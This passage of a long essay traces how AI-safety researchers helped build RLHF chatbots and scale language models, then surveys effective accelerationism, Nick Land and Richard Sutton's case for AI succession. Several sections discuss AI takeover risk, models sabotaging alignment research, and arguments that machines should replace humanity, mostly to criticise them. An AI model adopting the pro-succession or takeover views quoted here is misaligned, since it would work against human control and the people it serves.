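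Irving had meanwhile moved to DeepMind, where Demis Hassabis doubted that a system could get far on words without some contact with the world. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving reproduced his OpenAI paper "Language Is Enough" for his new colleagues. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's paper on Sparrow presented the chatbot as a way to improve alignment, but Ngo considers it important for Gemini, Google's commercial model. Hassabis later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

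Anthropic also had an RLHF chatbot in 2022, so three companies had one by the end of that year. Researchers who had taken up the subject because they feared AI had helped build all three. This is the most damaging fact in Ngo's history, and it doesn't depend on the researchers' motives.

### GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

Amodei wanted larger models partly because small ones were too weak for the safety experiments. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving recalled that his team struggled to make language models obey instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger". But Ngo understands that Christiano, also a safety researcher, opposed the strategy inside the company.

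In January 2020 Amodei's team published a paper on what are now called scaling laws. The team measured a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that loss falls smoothly as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. For computing power, *C*, the loss is roughly proportional to *C*^−0.05. Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 29 percent. These gains are small for the money, but they were regular enough that a company could now estimate how good a huge model would be before paying for it. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, argues that without such predictions nobody would have been willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

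Ngo had cited this paper as a sign that Amodei would publish even research that obviously sped up AI. He withdrew the claim after readers told him that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for GPT-3. In Hao's account, which henryaj quotes, many of OpenAI's researchers doubted this would work, and some thought growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him. Safety was probably not his only reason, since Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

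Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. Jaan Tallinn, who had put money into both DeepMind and Yudkowsky's institute, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Amodei has said that his group believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give models good values. He has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to take people you trust and pursue your own.

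In a March 2023 statement, Anthropic said that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that it expected some safety methods to work only on large models. It concluded that safety research needed an organisation that could train such models and still put safety first. Anthropic accepted that it had to weigh this against the risk of speeding up AI development.

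Anthropic initially showed some restraint. By the spring of 2022 it had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, but it kept Claude for research instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous for it. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for holding back. One of his readers wondered whether doing so had been a mistake even for safety, because Anthropic might otherwise have the public following and political influence that OpenAI has now. Anthropic later competed to build the strongest models.

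### How much did RLHF matter?

About two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF later anyway. In a footnote he added afterwards, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3 percent of four years is about four days).

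Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was astonished by this. ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and as far as he could see, RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that to RLHF. He added that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the meantime, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, which supports his case because Irving had come to DeepMind from the same team at OpenAI.

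Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could talk to it, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected people to notice soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released. He had also seen only modest differences between two models that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with full RLHF.

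A few weeks later Habryka found what he considered better evidence. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had apparently not gone through RLHF, and it behaved so erratically that he called it "economically unviable". But the claim that Microsoft had skipped RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the ordinary training badly. Ngo repeats the guess as fact, so his argument from Sydney is weaker than it looks.

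Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they seemed to. Habryka put total investment in AI at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was happy to accept that figure and thought the extra money might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that the extra investment would bring AGI forward by eight to sixteen weeks, because more of the money would go directly towards AGI. He also worried that Microsoft and Google were less careful than the companies then in the lead and would be harder for governments to regulate.

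Christiano conceded that the stronger argument against people like him was that they had helped to train large language models at all. On that view, the decision to scale up GPT-3 matters more than RLHF.

Ngo does not try to settle how much harm any of this did. He says nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, which is why people found it so easy to believe their own work was helping. His main criticism is that the researchers kept bringing about the opposite of what they wanted and accepted any argument that let them continue. He includes himself, and says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. His critics answer that he can't show the reasoning was bad without showing that the work did more harm than good. They also point out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small theoretical research group, which is an odd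 choice for people who mainly wanted money or status. Ngo conceded that RLHF might have been "a reasonable bet at the time" when a reader told him about Yudkowsky's praise for the summaries paper.

### Does safety research need the strongest models?

Some failures can't appear in a weak system. A model that can't plan, for example, can't carry out a planned deception, so researchers who want to study it may have to wait for a more capable model. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen once people had nearly dangerous systems. His own research supports this. He had hoped that experiments with debate and similar methods would become interesting with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the scale needed by a factor of about a hundred.

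But if the experiments weren't going to work for years, Christiano and his colleagues could have left RLHF to others and spent the time on problems that suited small models. He considers this the best argument that his work made little difference.

Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how people can supervise very capable AI, replied to Ngo that he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself. Marks thinks that starting with RLHF was good science, since nobody can tell whether debate helps without knowing how well RLHF works on its own. He also thinks that nearly any progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment faults. If so, the money that AI companies made from safety research doesn't show that the research did harm.

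Ngo objects to what Anthropic built in order to have something to study. Anthropic's first paper, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, said that earlier researchers had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no capable general-purpose AI to work on, but that researchers could now have one. Ngo finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment.

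Other readers argued that companies will sooner or later fix whatever annoys their customers, so a safety researcher who fixes it early mostly brings the next generation of models forward. That leaves fewer years to work on the problems that no customer complains about. Marks lists ways things could have gone worse, noting that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that they write out much of their reasoning in words people can read. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected, but he attributes most of that to luck.

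The need to study strong models is a good reason to have access to them, but a poor reason to build stronger models than those that already exist. In 2019, a researcher who wanted a large language model more or less had to help make it, but it is now easier to get access without doing so. Marks himself says that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way for anyone to improve the world. He recommends outside groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, along with the safety teams inside the companies.

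### Does building now prevent a jump later?

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, usually computer chips, that could allow a sudden leap in what AI can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous AI needs 1,000 units of computing power. If companies start with 1 unit and use ten times as much each year, they reach 1,000 after three years, with two weaker generations to learn from first. If they hold back for three years while factories keep making chips, somebody may then jump from 1 to 1,000 in a few months, so the dangerous system arrives slightly later but with much less warning.

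Christiano applied this argument to RLHF. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up when they saw their mistake. Sam Altman made a similar case for faster progress in algorithms. Ngo remembers hearing it from him in 2022 or 2023, and believing it. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Someone worried about a surplus of chips has no reason to make more of them, so Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman's two positions do conflict, though he may have changed his mind or had several motives.

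The argument works only if early progress doesn't increase the supply of whatever is holding AI back. In the invented example, the first year's products might attract investors who pay for more factories, leaving companies with 10,000 units after three years instead of 1,000. Something like this has happened. AI investment accounted for 39 percent of the growth in real US GDP in the first nine months of 2025, according to a figure Ngo cites. He also noticed that people used the argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, assuming that some other part would stay slow, so together they had reasons to speed up nearly everything.

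One defender of the argument replied that it concerned how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level, not when it gets there. If AI systems start to improve themselves while the world has fewer chips, they will do so more slowly, and people will have longer to react. This is a fair point, even if most of the improvement comes from better software. But another commenter answered that self-improvement now seems likely to begin just when spending on chips is rising fastest, which is about the worst possible time. Marks, who defends most of Christiano's other reasons, thinks the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". A later race might have been faster still, and there is no way to find out. But people who used the argument to justify building sooner were relying on a limit on chips, and their own success helped to remove that limit.

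### Will someone less careful build it anyway?

Some simple numbers, again invented, show when this argument works. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. A new, careful company has a 30 percent chance of taking the lead. If it enters the race, the risk becomes

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%.

By entering, the careful company has cut the risk by three percentage points, which would be worth a great deal if the catastrophe is human extinction. But another competitor also puts everyone under more pressure to hurry. If that pressure adds more than three points, the careful company has made the world more dangerous. Even if it stays careful itself, the benefit is gone if the new competition pushes the careless company's risk from 20 percent to just over 24.

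The benefit also depends on how much safer the careful company is. If it also has to hurry and only reduces its own risk to 18 percent, entering the race cuts total risk by 0.6 percentage points instead of 3. A very small amount of extra pressure would cancel that reduction.

The calculation also assumes that somebody will certainly build the dangerous system. If there was instead a one-in-four chance that nobody would build it until it was safe, the risk without the new company was 15 percent, and a company that made the race certain by entering would raise it to 17. So it matters a great deal who "someone else" was. Ngo points out that in 2022 the main rivals who might have released something like ChatGPT also employed people worried about AI, who were telling themselves that someone else would do it. Anthropic's case has a further difficulty, because Amodei pushed hard to scale up at OpenAI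 and later founded Anthropic to compete with the company he had helped strengthen. Ngo suggests that people in this position should choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do.

However, a few people did hold back ideas, and the ideas came out anyway. In early 2023 the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed giving language models room to write down their thoughts before answering, but published nothing about it because it would make the models more capable. A writer known as Janus had noticed a similar trick more than a year before it became common, and Ngo understands that she kept fairly quiet about it for the same reason. Both ideas are now standard. One researcher who had argued for keeping the trick quiet doubts that this made any difference and isn't sure he would do it again. So silence about an idea that others can easily find probably gains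 little time. A company's decision about ten thousand chips in 2019 may have mattered more, because very few people could have made it.

The calculation also leaves out some of what a careful company can do without leading the field. It can publish safety methods for its rivals to use and show governments what strong models can do. Marks says he doesn't work at Anthropic mainly to help it win, and as a test he asks whether he would be glad for every AI company to have his results. He admits he publishes less than he used to, because some of the work reveals details of how Anthropic trains its models and some would help competitors commercially.

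### Asking AI to solve the problem

The newest version of the dispute is about whether AI should do the alignment research. Ngo says Anthropic has been pushing hard for this over the past year, and suspects that Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021 and now works at Anthropic, had a lot to do with it. As Marks describes the plan, each generation of AI must not seize control, and must be capable and honest enough to help people make the next generation safe. If every generation meets both conditions, people could in principle reach very powerful AI without a disaster.

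Ngo objects that an AI that is good at alignment research will be nearly as good at making AI more capable, so the plan will speed up recursive self-improvement much more than its supporters expect. Ngo also argues that nobody can reliably tell how close a model is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until the day it failed. Marks replies that if the plan has any chance of working, it is worth making each generation of models a little less likely to sabotage the research and a little more useful for it. They disagree partly about how well people can check research they could not have done themselves, the problem Christiano hoped to reach through RLHF.

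Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and its safety committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to help from the inside. One former colleague objected that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, himself included, to behave with too little integrity. Another reader asked about the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI used to require of departing employees. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had not discussed it publicly before. This matters to anyone relying on insiders to raise the alarm, because some of them had signed such agreements.

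He was blunt in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and told the audience that nothing else he would say mattered more. By this he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person who tried to stop them would have as little success as one who tried to stop the US military.

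Christiano's estimates have risen, though by less than the headlines suggest. In September he put the risk of losing control at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his November estimate of the chance of a takeover in the next year. His new three-year figure was near 50 percent, but EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) notes that it applies only if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. The September figure had no such condition, so the two three-year figures are not directly comparable.

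Christiano now wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Summarising the interview in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) writes that Christiano thinks no single approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the answer during the intelligence explosion.

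This request is consistent with Christiano's case for RLHF. He had always expected time to be most valuable once dangerous systems were close, and had argued that starting early would make progress slower at that stage. But he now thinks the last stage could be extremely fast. In September he wrote that if AI takes over AI research completely, the next six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade.

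## What did effective accelerationism keep, and what did it reject?

The safety researchers who made AI more capable still thought it could be catastrophic. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) mostly think the catastrophe is imaginary. They share the safety community's belief that AI will transform the world, and conclude that people should build it as fast as they can. Some also accept that machines may replace humanity, and hope they do. The movement defined itself against AI risk writers but took most of its ideas from elsewhere, especially thermodynamics, free-market economics and the philosopher Nick Land.

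### A philosophy from late-night Twitter

During the Covid pandemic, a few pseudonymous users began meeting in Twitter voice chatrooms to talk about where the world was going. Many of them worked for large technology companies and found the work stifling. Around 1 June 2022, one of them tweeted, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys". Know Your Meme lists the tweet among the earliest known references to effective accelerationism (e/acc).

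The best known of the group called himself Beff Jezos, after Amazon's founder. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Google. Nadia Asparouhova writes in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, that he quit a big technology company after three years, sold his car, moved in with his parents and bought $100,000 worth of chips to start a business. He now runs Extropic, which develops computing hardware.

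The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a conversation recorded on diyhpl.us, Verdon recalled that the founders "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. He also reversed the altruists' advice about donations. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, he called giving to charity a waste because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does.

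E/acc also appealed to people who had nothing to do with AI, which mockery of effective altruism doesn't explain. Asparouhova thinks e/acc was a reaction to years of public anger at technology companies. Verdon said that engineers had learned to hate themselves, and that he wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". Those who took an interest included the investor Marc Andreessen; Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former official.

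Verdon and another founder, known as bayeslord, have repeatedly said that they support work on alignment. Bayeslord called it "reliability engineering" and thought it valuable, but wanted the people he called "apocalyptoids" to lose. The founders thus kept a small part of the caution, as a way to make products that work, but rejected the idea that anyone should wait for alignment work.

### From thermodynamics to a duty to accelerate

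The fullest statement of the philosophy is a list of short points that Verdon and his co-author posted on 10 July 2022. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, call it a "physics-first view". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing free energy, which is energy that can do work, and using it up. Living things do this, so physics favours life.
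2. Intelligence helps living things to find energy and other resources, so physics favours intelligence too.
3. Companies, states and civilisations are like very large organisms. Markets send resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Nobody can understand such a system well enough to control it from above, and attempts to control it reduce the variety that it needs in order to adapt.
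5. People should therefore let the process run and help it to go faster, towards what the two authors call the "technocapital singularity".

AI risk writers would accept much of this, since they also think that intelligence brings power and that more resources help with almost any goal. Beff Jezos and bayeslord even write that higher forms of intelligence will be better at capturing resources and that nature will therefore favour them, which they offer as a reason not to worry about AGI. In Joe Carlsmith's version of the AI risk argument, much the same observation is a reason to worry, because people could be on the losing side.

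The practical disagreement begins at the fourth step. Jezos and bayeslord support that step with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each, the other half leaves three, and offspring take after their parents. Three-quarters of the next generation come from the fitter half, so the average number of offspring rises from two to 2.5. If everybody had left two offspring, the average would have stayed at two.

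This is a good argument for letting companies try different things, as long as their failures are small. When a bad restaurant closes, the city still has others. But people who warn about superintelligence argue that one failed experiment could kill the whole population. Fisher's theorem wouldn't help in that case, because there would be no next generation to learn from the failure.

The two authors briefly answer the fear of mindless machines. They expect consciousness to appear once intelligence is great enough, and they think unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They give no evidence for this, and a conscious machine could still be hostile. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* suggested that the real dispute was whether markets align AI by themselves. Someone who believes they do can expect AI to serve people because people are its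 customers. But customers will refuse to buy a harmful product only if they learn of the harm in time and still have the power to refuse.

### Does physics favour life?

The first step of the argument comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter behaves when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay posted on LessWrong, works through his derivation and finds no mistake in it, but e/acc misapplies it.

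England started from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Take any process, and compare its probability with the probability of the same process running backwards. The ratio is

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^ΔS,

where ΔS is the entropy produced, roughly a measure of how much useful energy has turned into useless heat. If ΔS is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. This is why rolling billiard balls slow down and warm the cloth, while warm cloth never sets the balls rolling.

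England extended the result to compare two states that a system might end up in. A state that turns more energy into heat has an advantage, all else being equal. But three other things matter: how close each state is to equilibrium, how easily the system could get back from it, and how much the heat produced varies between the routes to it. In a real system, these can easily outweigh the advantage from producing more heat. Mercury has no life, for example, though it turns about as much sunlight into heat as the Earth does.

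A living thing may not increase total entropy. Sunlight that falls on a tree eventually becomes heat, as does sunlight that falls on bare soil. England's equation also applies only to systems with an outside source of energy. The Earth has the Sun, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source, so we can't use the equation to infer the universe's "will". And if the goal were to produce entropy, throwing everything into a black hole would produce far more than founding a civilisation.

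Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't follow that people ought to help the tendency along. For most of history a large share of children died of natural causes, and nobody thinks parents were wrong to try to prevent it. Jezos and bayeslord also face a dilemma. If the tendency is as strong as gravity, it will continue without a movement to assist it. If people can resist it, they have a choice, and the tendency alone gives them no reason to choose either way.

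An accelerationist can repair the argument by adding the premise that growth is good for people. This is reasonable, and most AI risk writers accept it for most technologies. But the argument then no longer depends on the physics, and the dispute is again about whether AI in particular would be good for people.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen relied on this same premise. He had talked with the e/acc founders on Twitter by March 2023, and that October *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) put Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". He left out their appeal to the will of the universe and argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that markets are the best way to develop it, and that nearly all of the benefit goes to the public.

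Andreessen supports the last point with the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The finding is about benefits, but the same reasoning applies to harm. A company that keeps 2 percent of the gains from a technology may also bear only a small part of the harm if it goes wrong, which gives it too little reason to be careful.

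Andreessen fully accepts that AI will be very powerful. He expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will raise human capabilities to "unimagined heights", although elsewhere in the manifesto he writes that "change only happens on the margin". He puts "existential risk" first in a list of ideas he blames for six decades of demoralisation. He also claims that slowing AI causes deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them "is a form of murder".

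To take an invented example, if AI could prevent ten million deaths a year, delaying it by a year would allow ten million deaths. If AI killed all eight billion people, 800 times as many would die. The delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points. Andreessen can call delay murder only if he is confident that the danger is smaller than this or that waiting wouldn't reduce it.

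The manifesto contains no argument for such confidence, but he had offered one in June 2023, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This answers a fear of machines with human emotions but not Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that a system makes plans and pursues goals, whether or not it is alive.

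### Nick Land and runaway capital

Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s. Land later became a leading writer of the "Dark Enlightenment", an online movement of right-wingers sceptical of liberal democracy. Jezos and bayeslord also credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

Land's accelerationism is a theory about feedback. Old steam engines had a governor that closed the valve when the engine ran too fast. This is negative feedback, which keeps a machine steady. Positive feedback does the opposite, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. Land thinks capitalism runs on positive feedback, because profits pay for better machines, which bring more profits. His *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* compares the result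 to a brake failure. As the process speeds up, people have less time to decide anything about it, until they can no longer decide.

Land sees capital as an artificial intelligence, alien to humanity, that uses people for as long as it needs them. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on his philosophy, credits him with noticing real tendencies in capitalism but finds contradictions in his account. It also doubts that a runaway economy would reach its singularity before the climate crisis stopped it.

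When Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us", he keeps Land's idea of the machine but drops Land's claim that humans don't control it. This selective adoption is much like what the AI companies' critics describe, except that Land welcomed the frightening prospect Andreessen left out.

### Can a superintelligence want anything?

Land had read the AI risk writers closely, and he disagreed with them mainly about what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. As Taylor quotes it, the thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine's only goal could be to make paperclips. The thesis is important to the argument that AI is dangerous because, if it is true, nobody can count on a superintelligence to become kind as it becomes more intelligent.

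Land replied with an idea from the same literature, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself, gather resources and become more efficient. Bostrom and others treat these drives as means to some further end, but Land says they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in Pollack, *Of Machines and Monkeys*). He argues that everything animals value for its own sake developed from a means of survival. He also argues that an AI that cared only about improving its own intelligence would outcompete one that spent effort on paperclips or people.

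Land illustrates the choice with a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. He thinks refusing it would be self-defeating, because Gandhi has no more trustworthy guide to what is right than intelligence. But Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or first spend a few years working out which of his values he would want to keep.

The argument about competition has a similar gap. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips also has good reason to improve itself, since a smarter machine can make more of them later. It could keep up with Land's ideal machine while they compete and build its paperclip factories after winning. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, rejects Bostrom's thesis as he states it, because thinking does change what people value, but she also doesn't accept that all minds end up wanting the same thing.

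Land agrees with the pessimists that a superintelligence would ignore human wishes, which he calls "monkey business", but he takes its side. Pollack replies that if nature contains no higher purposes, people are free to choose their own, and that he is "with the monkeys". Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) objects that Land treats an outcome as justified because it is destined to happen, the same mistake that Jezos and bayeslord make with thermodynamics.

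### Ideas that make themselves true

Land and his colleagues at Warwick used the word "hyperstition" for an idea that makes itself true. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure, because customers who believe it withdraw their money. Fisher and Severini think the belief that AGI is inevitable could also make itself true, and warnings about AGI might spread that belief as easily as boasts about it.

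Nous Research, a company that releases AI models for anyone to download, came out of online circles that take such ideas seriously. One of its founders, Karan Malhotra, wrote WorldSim, a prompt that gets a chatbot to act as a computer that can simulate worlds. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes a conversation that Shanahan began with a prompt inspired by WorldSim. In it, Claude 3 Opus pretended to be a computer with godlike powers, announced the creation of a new intelligence and then spoke as the future Buddha. Shanahan and Singler list hyperstition among the themes of this conversation and another like it.

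Their paper is good evidence that Land's vocabulary appears in this sort of experiment, but it doesn't show that anyone founded Nous to fulfil a prophecy, since there are ordinary reasons to start an AI company. A fiction typed into a chatbot also differs from a hyperstition, which has to change what people do and not just what the chatbot writes next.

### How much came from the warnings?

The founders of e/acc certainly knew the argument about AI risk, since they bonded over making fun of it. It is much less clear that they got the idea that AI would be powerful from that argument. Andreessen cites Ray Kurzweil for the idea that technology feeds on its own advances, and cites Land, Friedrich Hayek and many economists for most of the rest. Jezos and bayeslord cite England and Land, and none of the three needed to read Bostrom to conclude that AI would be powerful.

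The two traditions have a common ancestor. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter's piece in Turing Church, traces e/acc's concerns to the Extropian mailing lists, where the young Yudkowsky also called for the Singularity as fast as possible. Both traditions also think on a cosmic scale. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes how effective altruists came to care about the enormous number of people who might live once humanity has spread into space. Jezos and bayeslord also want intelligence to spread to the stars.

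But wanting a vast future is a poor reason to hurry. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that if civilisation could last a billion years, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would therefore justify the delay. People who want a vast future and also want to rush must think that the risk is practically zero, that waiting wouldn't reduce it, or that machines could have the future in our place.

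Some critics doubt that the philosophy matters. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by Xenogothic, who writes about the older accelerationism, dismisses e/acc as market optimism under a new name. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, Molly White argues that effective altruism and e/acc both give a superficial philosophical justification for what Silicon Valley wanted to do anyway, and that both assume powerful AI will arrive soon. This criticism fits Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, better than it fits Verdon, who was posting anonymously about entropy before there was much money to be made from it.

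E/acc looks more like a reaction to the warnings than a selective reading of them. It took the safety community as its opponent and borrowed the "effective" in its name from that community's effective altruists. The warnings had much more influence on OpenAI's founders, who cited Bostrom's book as a reason to act.

### Should AI replace humanity?

Members of the movement disagree about whether it matters if AI replaces humans. Andreessen wants 50 billion people and thinks humans will always be the masters of technology. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and that some members, including Verdon, are "post-humanists". Business Insider overlooked this disagreement in a December 2023 headline, quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*, that accused the movement of not caring whether AI replaces humans as long as its members make money from it.

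The two authors' first reason is that most of the universe's free energy lies far from Earth, and they think minds will need a different kind of body to reach it. They also compare a preference for the human form to the old belief that the Earth was the centre of everything. Finally, they argue that humans would never have existed if every species had been able to prevent a new branch from splitting off. That is true, and we can be glad of it, but it gives the earlier species no reason to be glad, and our gratitude doesn't oblige us to make the same sacrifice for strangers.

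The most distinguished scientist to welcome a successor is Richard Sutton, who helped to create reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. He is not a product of the e/acc chatrooms. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* he argued that people should prepare for AI to take over from them, and should not resist. He set out his reasons in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

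1. No government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole, so people can't agree on how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, and says people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them. Larry Page held a similar view in his quarrel with Elon Musk, and Hans Moravec had called such machines our children long before.

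Sutton's premises make it plausible that AI will surpass people at some point, but we can't infer from them whether this will take ten years or a thousand, or what the successors will be like. The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because countries without a common government have agreed to limit nuclear testing and ban chemical weapons. Comparing AI to children assumes that it won't be dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Parents are usually happy for their children to outlive them, but not to kill them, and they hope to pass on something of what they care about.

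Someone could fully accept the idea of succession and still want to go slowly. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media firm, hopes for a "worthy successor" to humanity, so he wants governments to stop companies from racing to build an unworthy one. If machines will decide the future of life, it matters enormously that they have experiences and value something better than paperclips.

### Defensive acceleration

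Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to keep the enthusiasm for technology but restore concern about its dangers. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology usually leads to deaths, but made an exception for AI because it could become a new kind of mind that permanently ends human control. He proposed d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

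*d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended a one-day summit on d/acc in November 2024. The summit covered defences against disease, secure computing, ways for the public to work out what is true, and AI that no single company controls. This programme is easy to support because better vaccines and safer software would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

It is harder to say whether this would be enough. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them as well as help defenders fix them. Defences designed by people may also fail against something much cleverer than people. Buterin seems to have recognised the problem, since in January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if they saw warning signs. He therefore accepts the power and danger claims,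 and would act on the restraint claim if necessary.

In 2026 Vitalik Buterin debated Verdon on a podcast run by Andreessen's firm. The programme notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* list topics including thermodynamics, open-source software and whether to slow AI down. a16z crypto summed up e/acc as the view that "progress is the only path forward", and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully "or risk losing control".

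By then few people still put "e/acc" after their names, but several of its supporters had done well. O'Neill became US deputy health secretary in 2025, and Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued the 2023 podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

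The movement may have faded because it got much of what it wanted from Washington. Its central belief had also stopped being distinctive. In 2022 it was unusual to think that AI would change everything, but by 2026 a great many people did, including students worried about finding a job.

It is hard to tell how much of the political change e/acc caused. Andreessen had other reasons to want a different government. According to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the New York Times reported that Andreessen switched his support to Donald Trump because of Joe Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires.

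## Did forecasts and warnings help AI companies to raise money?

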